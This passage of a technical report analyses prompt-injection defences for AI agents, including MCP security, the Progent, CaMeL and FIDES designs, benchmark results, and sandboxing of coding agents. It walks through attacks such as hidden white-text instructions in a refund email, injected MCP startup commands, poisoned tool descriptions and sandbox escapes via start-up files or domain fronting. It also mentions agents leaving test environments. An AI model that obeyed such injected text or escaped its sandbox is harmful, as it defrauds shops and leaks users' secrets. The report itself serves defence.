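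This disclaimer is useful because it is explicit. A deployer should look for equally clear answers to these questions in a framework's policy. Does a successful prompt injection count as a vulnerability in itself, or only when it gets past a stated boundary? Who must protect the configuration files? Must everyone who shares an installation trust everyone else? A company that plans to serve a thousand shops from one installation should assume that the shops must trust each other, unless the policy is clear that they need not.

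### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, a security company challenged the reasoning behind the stdio exclusion. A client starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. The maintainers' guide gives an example of a harmful command that installs a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical design flaw, present in the official SDKs for every supported programming language. The company's researchers found several ways for an outsider to supply the command. Some AI products let anyone who could reach their web interface enter one. Nine of eleven directories of MCP servers accepted a malicious test entry. The researchers also ran commands on six production platforms. The post lists ten vulnerabilities in other developers' products and marks only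 three as patched.

A prompt injection can lead directly to the execution of a command. TechTalks' *Anthropic's MCP vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer who visits a hostile website containing hidden instructions for her coding assistant. The assistant then proposes adding a dangerous command to the local file that lists her MCP servers. In the coding tool Windsurf, the edit took effect and the command ran without the user clicking anything.

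OX Security argues that Anthropic could fix the problem in the SDKs, and so protect every product built on them, by accepting only commands that are on an approved list or declared in a manifest. OX says Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and leaving developers to sanitise their inputs.

TechTalks reports that LangChain and Microsoft gave the same answer as Anthropic. They mainly argued that a universal standard should be flexible and not strictly limit what developers can run. In their own texts, the maintainers also argue that the stdio transport crosses no trust boundary, because a user who starts a program has already given it the power to run code. They write in their guide that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable", but warn that it becomes dangerous when a separate proxy can start servers on request and an attacker obtains the proxy's token.

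The maintainers are right when the user chooses the command. The transport is meant to start programs, and a malicious program could do harm under almost any protocol. Their argument is weaker when someone else chooses the command, as in the Windsurf case, where an attacker gains the ability to run programs. The guide's consent rule arguably doesn't cover that case, because it applies to one-click installation, whereas the assistant edited a file.

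OX Security's remedy has gaps too. One of the ten vulnerabilities it lists is in Upsonic, which already restricted agents to a list of approved commands. Attackers could bypass the restriction through the arguments to npx, a permitted command that downloads and runs packages. A manifest might work better, but only if the agent can't edit it. The company's figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are also a poor guide to the risk any one deployer faces, because a copy of the SDK is exploitable this way only if untrusted input can reach the command. OX also sells a product that detects such configurations. Still, its examples show that many developers either didn't know sanitising was their job or did it badly, and safer SDK defaults would probably have protected some of them.

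Regardless of the dispute, protection against a hostile startup command is disclaimed, so the deployer has to supply it. She should keep the configuration file where the agent cannot write to it, keep user input out of commands, and run local servers in a sandbox.

### What frameworks do out of the box

Documentation seldom lists the checks a framework lacks, so the best way to learn its defaults is to run it or read its code. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) did some of both for *Delegation Without Trust*. Both work at VotalAI, which sells a product that controls what agents may do, so they have a commercial interest in finding that frameworks lack such controls.

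They examined four threats:

- a hijacked agent misuses authority that it legitimately holds, as a confused deputy
- an attacker steals a token and uses it from somewhere else
- injected text gets an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its share of the work requires

They ran only one framework, LangGraph 1.2.10, replacing the model with a script that made calls outside the agent's task. LangGraph carried out the calls. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI 1.15.13 and Microsoft's AutoGen 0.7.5, and judged MCP from the text of the July revision. By their account, none of the three frameworks stops any of the four threats by default. MCP partly limits the use of stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server, but does not prevent the other three threats.

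Using a script in place of a model is reasonable for an untrusted-model test. A script cannot show how often a real model would obey an injection, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. The evidence is weaker for CrewAI and AutoGen because a check could exist outside the code the authors inspected. They also report that a "default runtime" failed against all four threats. That result adds little, because they wrote the runtime, gave it one broad token for everything and let the model decide what was permitted.

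Their ratings of MCP need some correction. They credit MCP with providing short-lived tokens by default, but the specification only recommends them. Two of their tables also contradict each other. One gives MCP partial credit for replacing and revoking credentials and none for audit records, and the other does the reverse.

The main finding is better supported than these details. Dantuluri and Sundi cite independent work which found that, by default, LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit don't check the arguments of a model's tool call against what the agent is authorised to do. If the refund agent runs on LangGraph and an email persuades the model to request a $5,000 refund, LangGraph will run the refund tool. Any refusal has to come from the tool or the payment service.

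This isn't a bug in LangGraph, since, as the authors acknowledge, none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. A deployer who knows about the missing check can add it herself or get it from a separate product. Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorization broker for this purpose, and Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that intercepts tool calls, limits their rate and applies approval rules. One of its design principles is "Fail closed by default", meaning that every component must deny a request when an error occurs. This default applies only after someone has installed the gateway, and only to calls that go through it, so the property belongs in the second class.

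### The properties sorted

The table applies the four classes to MCP's July 2026 revision and to the framework versions that Dantuluri and Sundi examined. For MCP, "enforced by default" means every conforming program must provide the property, so deployers still have to check that their program conforms. A new version can move a property from one class to another.

| Property | Class | What the deployer still has to do |
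|---|---|---|
| An MCP server reached over HTTP checks which website a browser's request comes from | Enforced by default | Test it with a request from the wrong site |
| An MCP server cannot send a client unprompted requests for input | Enforced by default | Make sure both sides use the July revision |
| An MCP server rejects tokens meant for other services | Available if switched on | Choose a server that supports authorization, and send it a wrong token |
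| A gateway denies a tool call when one of its checks hits an error | Available if switched on | Install the gateway and close every route around it |
| Access tokens expire quickly | Recommended only | Set the lifetime at the authorization server |
| Tokens carry only the permissions a task needs | Recommended only | Restrict the scopes that the agent can obtain |
| A person can refuse any MCP tool call | Recommended only | Choose a client that asks, or build the step into the harness |
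| An MCP client runs local servers in a sandbox | Recommended only | Supply the sandbox |
| The stdio transport protects client and server from each other | Disclaimed | Run only trusted servers, and protect the startup commands |
| A change to an approved MCP tool needs a new approval | Disclaimed, since no rule requires it | Record the approved version and block changes to it |
| LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen refuses tool calls beyond the agent's authority | Disclaimed | Put the check in the tool or the service behind it |
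| Authority narrows each time one agent passes work to another | Disclaimed | Issue each agent its own, narrower credential |

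## Designs that hold when the model is hijacked

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen run any tool call the model generates. Some research harnesses block certain calls even when an attacker fully controls the model. Three designs from 2025 represent the main approaches. Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. CaMeL locks the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trust, and blocks calls that would break the rules for those labels.

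One email to the refund agent shows how the designs differ. Dana has two orders, 5120 for a $40 lamp and 5133 for a $90 chair. She writes that the lamp arrived broken. Below her signature, in white text on a white background, she tells the agent to also refund order 7731 and paste the shop's customer list into the reply. Order 7731 belongs to a friend and cost $80. The payment service's rules allow that refund because it is under $100 and goes back to the card that paid.

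All three designs assume that the user's request can be trusted. An incoming email, rather than a user, starts the refund agent. The shop therefore has to supply a standing instruction, such as "refund the sender's order if it arrived damaged, and reply", and pass the email in as data. If the harness treated the email as the user's request, Dana's text would be trusted and most of the protection would disappear.

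### Rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and the checker blocks any call that no rule allows. A policy for Dana's email might look like this in simplified notation:

```
allow find_orders   when customer = dana@example.com
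allow issue_refund  when order = 5120 and amount <= 40
allow issue_refund  when order = 5133 and amount <= 90
allow send_reply    when to = dana@example.com
```

If the model obeys the white text and requests a refund for order 7731, the checker blocks the request because it fails the conditions of both refund rules. The checker also blocks the call to export the customer list, because no rule covers that tool. The agent gets an error message and can carry on with the lamp.

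Few deployers would write new rules for every task, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. By then the model has read tool results, and an attacker may be behind a revision. An SMT solver, a program that can settle whether one logical condition implies another, therefore compares the old policy with the new one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

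A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A revision that would allow any new call needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*.

This property sets an upper limit, but it doesn't ensure that the set shrinks when it should. Suppose the first policy allowed any refund up to $100 and relied on the model to narrow it to Dana's orders after looking them up. A hijacked model can leave the policy unchanged, so order 7731 stays refundable. Only the limits in the first policy and in the fixed "generic" rules hold. A deployer can add these rules, and the model cannot override their prohibitions. The shop should therefore have ordinary code fill in the order numbers and amounts from its database before any model reads the email.

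For the guarantee to hold, the shop has to trust the checker, the order database, the mail server's verification of Dana's address and whoever approves expansions. It also has to get the rules right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policy writing error-prone and notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

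AGATE, a 2026 successor by Zhang and colleagues, adds memory to this kind of check. It ties each approval to the exact arguments of a call, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses, so nobody can reuse a clerk's approval of $40 on order 5120 for another order. An operator can also cap the total that repeated calls may spend. AGATE works with three production harnesses, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode and OpenClaw, without changes to their code.

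### A plan made before the email is read

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison, the *dual LLM* pattern, which gives planning and reading to separate models. CaMeL works in four steps:

1. A *privileged* model receives the trusted instruction and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
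3. Where the program has to make sense of text, it passes the text to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks the deployer's policies before every tool call.

For the refund agent, the program looks up the sender's orders, uses the quarantined model to identify which one arrived damaged, refunds that order and sends a standard reply. The privileged model writes the program without reading Dana's white text, so the program contains no step that exports the customer list or issues a second refund.

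*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property *control-flow integrity*. It means that a plan based only on trusted information determines which tools can run and in what order. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it can't add a branch.

Control-flow integrity does not protect the arguments passed to a tool. The white text may get the quarantined model to answer "7731", and the program would then refund the friend's order instead of the lamp. To prevent this, the deployer has to write a policy for the refund tool that requires the order number to come from the database's list of the sender's orders. The number 7731 came from the email, so the interpreter refuses the call. The policy still has to let the email influence which of Dana's own orders the program refunds, or no email could lead to a refund.

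A deployer using CaMeL has to trust the interpreter, the tool descriptions and the privileged model. Trusting the privileged model is a substantial assumption because it writes the plan. The untrusted-model test supposes that an attacker controls the model, and an attacker who wrote the plan is not restricted by having to follow it. CaMeL passes this test for the quarantined model, but it protects the privileged model only by keeping hostile text away from it. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into her request, that protection fails and only the tool policies remain as a defense.

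### Labels for secrecy and trust

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to each piece of data. The *integrity* label is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* label can be a list of the people who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result.

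Dana's email is untrusted, and its readers are Dana and the staff. The customer list is trusted, but only staff may read it. A reply that draws on both is untrusted, and its readers are

{Dana, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}.

The deployer then writes policies for the tools. Two are fundamental:

- A tool with serious consequences may run only if the call and its arguments derive from trusted data.
- A tool that sends data out may run only if everyone who would receive the data is among its permitted readers.

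The confidentiality policy blocks the reply containing the customer list because Dana is not in {staff}. The integrity policy blocks the refund for order 7731 because the model has read the email and is therefore working from untrusted data.

The integrity policy would also block the legitimate refund for the lamp. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. A quarantined model reads the email and answers a question in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type, so the shop can accept an untrusted yes or no, or a choice from a short list, while rejecting untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) limits the attacker's influence through a choice among n options to at most log₂ n bits. If the options are "lamp", "chair" and "neither", Dana's email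 can contribute about 1.6 bits, which isn't enough to name her friend's order.

For confidentiality, FIDES enforces a formal property called *explicit secrecy*. If the agent makes the same sequence of tool calls on two databases that differ only in their secret data, the public results must be the same. The property doesn't cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of sequence, which might differ between the two databases.

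FIDES is designed to work even if hostile text hijacks the main model. The untrusted label stays with the context, and the harness checks it whatever the model writes. But the deployer has to trust the label-tracking code and get every label right.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework. It falls into the earlier category of protections that are available if switched on. A developer labels what each tool returns and can set `accepts_untrusted` to false on a tool such as the one that issues refunds. The framework treats unlabeled output as trusted and public, so one missing label on the mail tool would let Dana's instructions through. The framework can also turn a refusal into a request for human approval. A shop that wants a guarantee should leave this option off, because most developers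 in the study described earlier approved a dangerous command.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack) and about 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through injected text. Testers measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds.

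Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with a newer model, GPT-5.2. They also built a successor, Randori, in LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. A proof checker has verified the theorems about how LLMbda's interpreter handles those labels.

| Design | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no defence | GPT-4o | 84% | 152 |
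| FIDES with policies | GPT-4o | 50% | 0 |
| Progent, approving every expansion | GPT-4o | About the same as without Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% |
| CaMeL without policies, banking only | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, banking only | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, banking only | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The percentages for FIDES and the basic agent are simple averages over the four settings. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent also enforces policies. FIDES's task completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. It also takes more time and tokens, because each question to the quarantined model adds a step.

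FIDES's result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa's group marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, which a deployer couldn't do without knowing the attacks in advance. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right and that they are necessary, since attackers succeeded 21 times when the researchers switched the checks off.

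Progent's 1.0% comes from a deliberately permissive setting that approves every expansion, so it is a measured rate and not a guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests review would be manageable.

The banking results are less precise. They cover 16 tasks with three runs each, and the margins of error on task success are around 20 percentage points or more. Even so, the drop from 67% to 38% suggests that CaMeL's policies make the agent much less useful. Randori did better partly because its plans are allowed to *endorse* (declare trusted) some untrusted values. Without endorsement, its task success fell from 75% to 63% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. A deployer who allows endorsement has to review what the plans endorse, because the integrity guarantee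 no longer covers those values.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, after dividing AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance. AgentDojo has probably become too easy to show whether a defence is effective or the model would have resisted the attacks without it.

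Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate over five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent put untrusted data into its instructions to another, whose privileged model then treated those instructions as trusted. The group's extension, multi-CaMeL, sends data between agents through a separate channel, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded against it on any model. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success for those two models by less than one additional point.

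### What still gets through

If Dana's lamp is fine but she claims in visible text that it was damaged, every check passes and she gets $40 that she doesn't deserve. She can also falsely claim that the chair arrived broken and get $90 instead. The policies permit that refund because the chair's order, 5133, is one of her own. The designs limit her to refunds on things she bought, and the shop has to provide any further protection, for instance by asking for a photograph.

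None of the designs ensures that text is true. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. If the refund agent summarised complaints for a clerk, a hostile email could make it write that a manager had already approved the refund. The agent would make no forbidden tool call, but the clerk might issue the refund herself.

An agent can also leak secrets through its choice of action. Suppose the shop's database privately flags some customers as suspected fraudsters, and the agent sends them a different standard reply. Neither reply contains any secret text, but a customer who knows both can tell whether the shop suspects her. Explicit secrecy permits this. A stronger property, *noninterference*, rules it out by preventing secret data from affecting anything outsiders can see. Costa's group considers noninterference too restrictive for practical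 agents. Garby's group proved a version of it for LLMbda that allows leaks only through whether a program finishes.

CaMeL tries to track this kind of leak, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "friendly reply" and changes it if the customer has a fraud flag. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program carries out the change. For a customer without a flag, the program skips the change, so the variable stays public and the friendly reply reveals that there is no flag. Dana can't write the plan, so she can exploit this gap only if the plan happens to have this structure. The second gap is that the loop that restarts a failed program runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and repeated attempts could reveal that secret one bit at a time.

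A plan with many branches gives an attacker more paths to choose from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. These agents' plans often include a step that closes a website's cookie notice, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering* because the attacker picks a path that the plan already contains. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces COBRA, a defence that fixes in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases, or about 98%.

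### Filters and model training

Many deployers rely instead on injection classifiers and the model's training, which make successful attacks rarer but don't limit what a successful attack can do. If a classifier misses Dana's white text and the model obeys it, she gets her friend's refund and the customer list. A correct tool policy limits her to at most a refund on her own orders, even if the model obeys her completely.

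In tests, attackers who know a filter and can adapt to it have generally got past it, and Foerster and colleagues therefore call pattern-based defences fragile. Classifiers can do badly even against fixed attacks. Shi's group tested three on AgentDojo, and each missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

Filters and training are still worth adding. In one of Shi's tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without a defence and in 0.5% with Progent. With Progent, attacks on GPT-4o, a less resistant model, succeeded in 1.0% of cases, so the model's training and the policy seem to complement each other. A filter can also catch attacks that rules on tool calls don't cover, such as an email that tries to falsify a summary. The shop should still set its refund rules as if it had no filter.

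### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to strict designs is that they prevent agents from doing what people want them for. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count FIDES's failures on these tasks as intended, because strangers who can write to a file shouldn't be able to direct payments, but a user who wants a bill paid will still consider this a failure. In their classification, the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of workspace tasks.

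CaMeL has a related difficulty. If a tool result shows that the job needs another step, CaMeL can't add it as an ordinary agent would, and can only follow the branches already in its plan. The difficulty is greatest for agents that operate a computer, because almost anything might appear on the screen. Foerster's version retained at most 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

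Better models can complete more tasks under these restrictions. FIDES with policies completed 41% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids, so the deployer has to decide whether that task is worth the risk.

The objection applies most to a general assistant, whose owner may ask for anything, and much less to the refund agent, which does the same job for every email. The shop could write CaMeL's program by hand once and leave out the privileged model. A language model would only read each complaint and choose among the sender's orders, and ordinary code would do everything else.

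## Running an agent on one machine

Fixed plans suit a coding agent badly because nobody can write the plan before the agent has read the code, so most of the agent's limits have to come from the machine it runs on. Suppose the refund agent's developer uses a coding agent to fix a bug on her laptop. The laptop also holds an SSH key that opens the shop's servers, a file of cloud passwords, a GitHub token and the live payment key. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code an agent generates can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has.

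She can reduce that access by removing secrets, restricting files and outgoing traffic, confining each tool server, and requiring approval for a few kinds of action. Approval comes last because it is the least reliable.

### Removing and brokering secrets

A secret is safest when it isn't on the machine. To fix a refund bug, the developer needs only the payment service's test key, which moves no money. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex supplies secrets while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts.

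If the agent has to use a credential, a separate program called a *broker* can hold it. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code as *masking*. A command gets a placeholder instead of the GitHub token, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real token into requests to hosts the developer has listed. If she lists none, the proxy inserts it into requests to every allowed domain, so she should list only GitHub's API. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code cannot mask credential files and blocks access to them instead. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so a credential file she forgets to list stays readable.

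A broker that forwards any request still lets the agent choose the address, and McKerchar warns that a hijacked agent could make the broker send the secret to an attacker. For the three to five most sensitive services, he recommends tools with fixed formats, running in a separate container. The broker then builds the whole request, and the agent picks only the tool and its parameters. A hijacked agent could still issue refunds through such a tool, so the payment service needs its own limits.

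### What a sandbox shares with its host

A *sandbox* restricts what a program can reach. The main types differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What separates it from the host |
|---|---|---|
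| Process sandbox | The kernel, and all files except those the rules block | Rules that the kernel applies to one program and anything it starts |
| Container | The kernel, and any folders the developer mounts | Its own file tree and its own view of running processes |
| Container with gVisor | Mounted folders, and limited use of the kernel | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's requests |
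| Small virtual machine | The physical hardware, and any folders the developer shares | Its own kernel on virtual hardware |

A process sandbox is easier to set up than a container or a virtual machine. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap on Linux. A container hides the developer's home folder unless she mounts it, but a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host can let a program escape. McKerchar cites the Copy.Fail vulnerability as a recent reminder. To escape a virtual machine, an attacker has to break the software that simulates its hardware, which is usually harder.

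Even the stronger types of isolation give the agent access to whatever the developer shares. Docker's small virtual machines give the agent access to selected files, networks and secrets, although Docker advertises that they leave it "no path back to the host". A container offers no protection if the developer mounts Docker's control socket in it, because a program that can use the socket can start another container with access to the whole machine. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and reached other systems.

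### Why file limits need network limits

For *AgentBound* (2026), Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues wrote a malicious MCP server that tries to steal an SSH key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but couldn't send it. Blocking access to the key file as well stopped the server from reading the key.

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has an optional sandbox. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, its default on macOS confines writing to the project folder but allows broad reading and network access. An injected command could therefore read the developer's SSH key and upload it, though it couldn't overwrite the key.

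A command can get around a sandbox's network limits if the sandbox doesn't also limit file writes. A command that can write anywhere can add a line to the file that the user's terminal runs at start-up. The next time the user opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Even with both kinds of limit, an allowed domain may be too broad. The developer's agent needs github.com to fetch code, but an attacker can open an account there and have a command upload the developer's files to it. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the hostname the command gives it and normally doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a command may be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one behind the same provider, a technique called *domain fronting*. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

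### The defaults of three coding agents

The table compares the documented defaults of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor for shell commands on the user's own machine. The sandbox in Claude Code is off by default, so Claude Code's entries in the other four rows describe the sandbox after the user has switched it on. For Cursor, the table shows Auto-review, its recommended mode.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
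|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | On for commands that can run inside it |
| Reading | Almost the whole computer | Blocking particular files is optional | Outside the project too, except protected files |
| Writing | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Network | No domains until someone approves them | Off | Dozens of built-in domains |
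| If a command needs more access | The model can ask to run it outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval | A classifier reviews it |

Codex has the strictest defaults of the three. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists the domains its sandbox allows by default, including github.com and several storage services where anyone can rent space. Since October 2026, Cursor users have been able to require approval for reading outside the project, but the setting is off by default.

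Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't by itself provide a guarantee. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can retry it with a parameter that turns the sandbox off, and under the untrusted-model test the attacker controls that parameter. Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code then refuses the retry, runs it without review, or has a person or a classifier review it. A permission rule that allows all `curl` commands, which a developer might add to avoid repeated prompts, also approves running them outside the sandbox.

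She can turn off these retries with the setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands`. She should also set `failIfUnavailable`, because Claude Code otherwise runs commands without a sandbox when a component is missing. Commands she has exempted from the sandbox still run outside it. An exemption for `docker compose` is especially risky, since the agent can edit the project file that determines what Docker runs.

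Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The tools that read and edit files follow permission rules instead, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. For unattended work without permission prompts, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells users to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

### A permission list for each tool server

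If all the tool servers share one sandbox, each can use the access that the others need. A weather server could read the project's code if it ran in the same container as the file server. *AgentBound* gives each MCP server its own container and a permission list modelled on Android's, where an app declares what it may need and the system refuses everything else.

The server's author writes a *manifest* that names general capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the server starts, the user chooses which folders and web addresses it may use. AgentBound then makes only those folders available in the container, passes in only the approved environment variables and sets firewall rules for the approved addresses. If the agent requests a type of permission that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops.

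Few developers would write manifests unprompted, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft them for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers and report an accuracy of 80.9%, but most developers never replied, and the figure rests on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them favourable. They also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the drafts matched 96.5% of the individual decisions in these. Most mismatches were permissions missing from the drafts, which would make a server fail but wouldn't give it too much access.

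They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked nine of the attacks, or 64%, including one it stopped only partly. For example, a fake Google Maps server secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the firewall blocked the connection. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation on average, and about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up.

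The 64% depends on which attacks the collections contain. AgentBound can stop a server from exceeding its permissions, but it can't stop misuse of permissions the user has granted. In one of the attacks it missed, a server that tells the time had a tool description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. Both servers stayed within their permissions. Bühler's group also wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing, and a user who doesn't expect an attack might grant more permissions than they did.

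AgentBound also has a gap during installation, because it downloads and installs the server's package before it applies the firewall rules. It seems a malicious installation script could therefore send out anything already in the container. Building the container in advance, without secrets, would avoid this.

Limiting what a server can read also keeps secrets out of the model's context. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted recognisable strings in the files, environment variables and tool arguments of MCP servers. For 12 of the 33 servers they explored further, some of those strings appeared in output that a model would read. That count would include a server that only repeated its arguments, so it doesn't measure how many servers leaked secrets.

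### Why local services are still reachable

A service that accepts only local connections is still exposed to web pages in the user's browser, which is why MCP requires servers to check the Origin header. MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, had a serious flaw of this kind (CVE-2025-49596). The Inspector runs a local proxy that starts whichever server the developer requests, but the proxy didn't check who sent the request. A hostile web page could make the developer's browser send the proxy a command, which the proxy would run with the developer's permissions. A firewall against incoming connections wouldn't have helped, since the request came from the developer's own laptop. Version 0.14.1, released in June 2025, added a secret token for each session and a check on where requests come from.

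A sandboxed command may also use local services to get out. On macOS, one Claude Code setting lets sandboxed commands connect to every service on the machine. If one of these is a debugger that requires no password, a command can use it to run code outside the sandbox. An attacker can also point an innocent-looking domain name at a local address. Codex and Claude Code both check for this, but OpenAI calls the Codex check "best-effort" and recommends further network controls for anyone who expects such attacks.

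Attackers can also reach a local agent through files the developer downloads. The fake Maps server assembled the attacker's address from a series of numbers, so searching its code for suspicious addresses would have found nothing. A downloaded project can also contain a Claude Code settings file that, by default, can exempt commands from the sandbox, although those commands still go through the usual permission checks. Claude Code ignores these exemptions if the developer turns off unsandboxed retries with a command-line setting, or if her administrator turns them off.

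The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex both prevent commands from changing the agent's own settings and certain Git files, even inside the project folder. Without this protection, an injected command could add an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox in the next session.

### Which actions need approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is expected. But in the study described earlier, the 1,053 paid testers also approved most of the dangerous commands, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

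In the same study, human review added little to a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and people may be more careful with their own projects than with a test environment. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that a developer should save her attention for a few requests.

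A sandbox makes this possible, because routine commands can run inside it without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists kinds of action that its classifier should block unless the user has clearly authorised them, and these are also good candidates for human approval:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions
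- running code from unknown sources or searching for credentials
- skipping reviews or changing systems that other people use

For the refund agent's developer, this would include publishing code and connecting to the live payment service, but not running tests or editing files that version control can restore.

An approval request has to show what the action will do. The model's description isn't good evidence of that, since an attacker may have written it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier judges an action, so that they can't lead the classifier to approve it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does.

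People who approve commands need the same information. The request should show the full command, the contents of any new script it runs, the destination, the data and credentials involved, whether the command runs outside the sandbox, and how long the approval lasts. A developer who sees only `git push origin main` can't tell whether it will send her code to a public or a private repository.

Current products implement parts of this. When Cursor asks to read a file outside the project, it gives the full path and the reason. Gemini CLI names the additional folders or network access a command needs, and the approval covers only that run. Codex always asks before it uses an MCP tool labelled destructive, but the server supplies the label, so a hostile server can leave it out.

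### What remains after sandboxing

When the sandbox is on and commands cannot bypass it, the operating system limits which files the agent's commands can open and where they can connect, whatever the model writes. This guarantee holds as long as the kernel, the sandbox software and the settings are sound. It limits even the attack that Willison thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which a program steals data while appearing to download model files. The program would still run, but it could read only what the sandbox exposes and send it only to allowed destinations.

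Everything the agent needs for its job remains at risk. A hijacked agent that can read the project can leak the code to any allowed site that accepts uploads. The harness also sends the model provider whatever the model reads, with or without a sandbox. An agent with permission to push to GitHub can push the wrong files.

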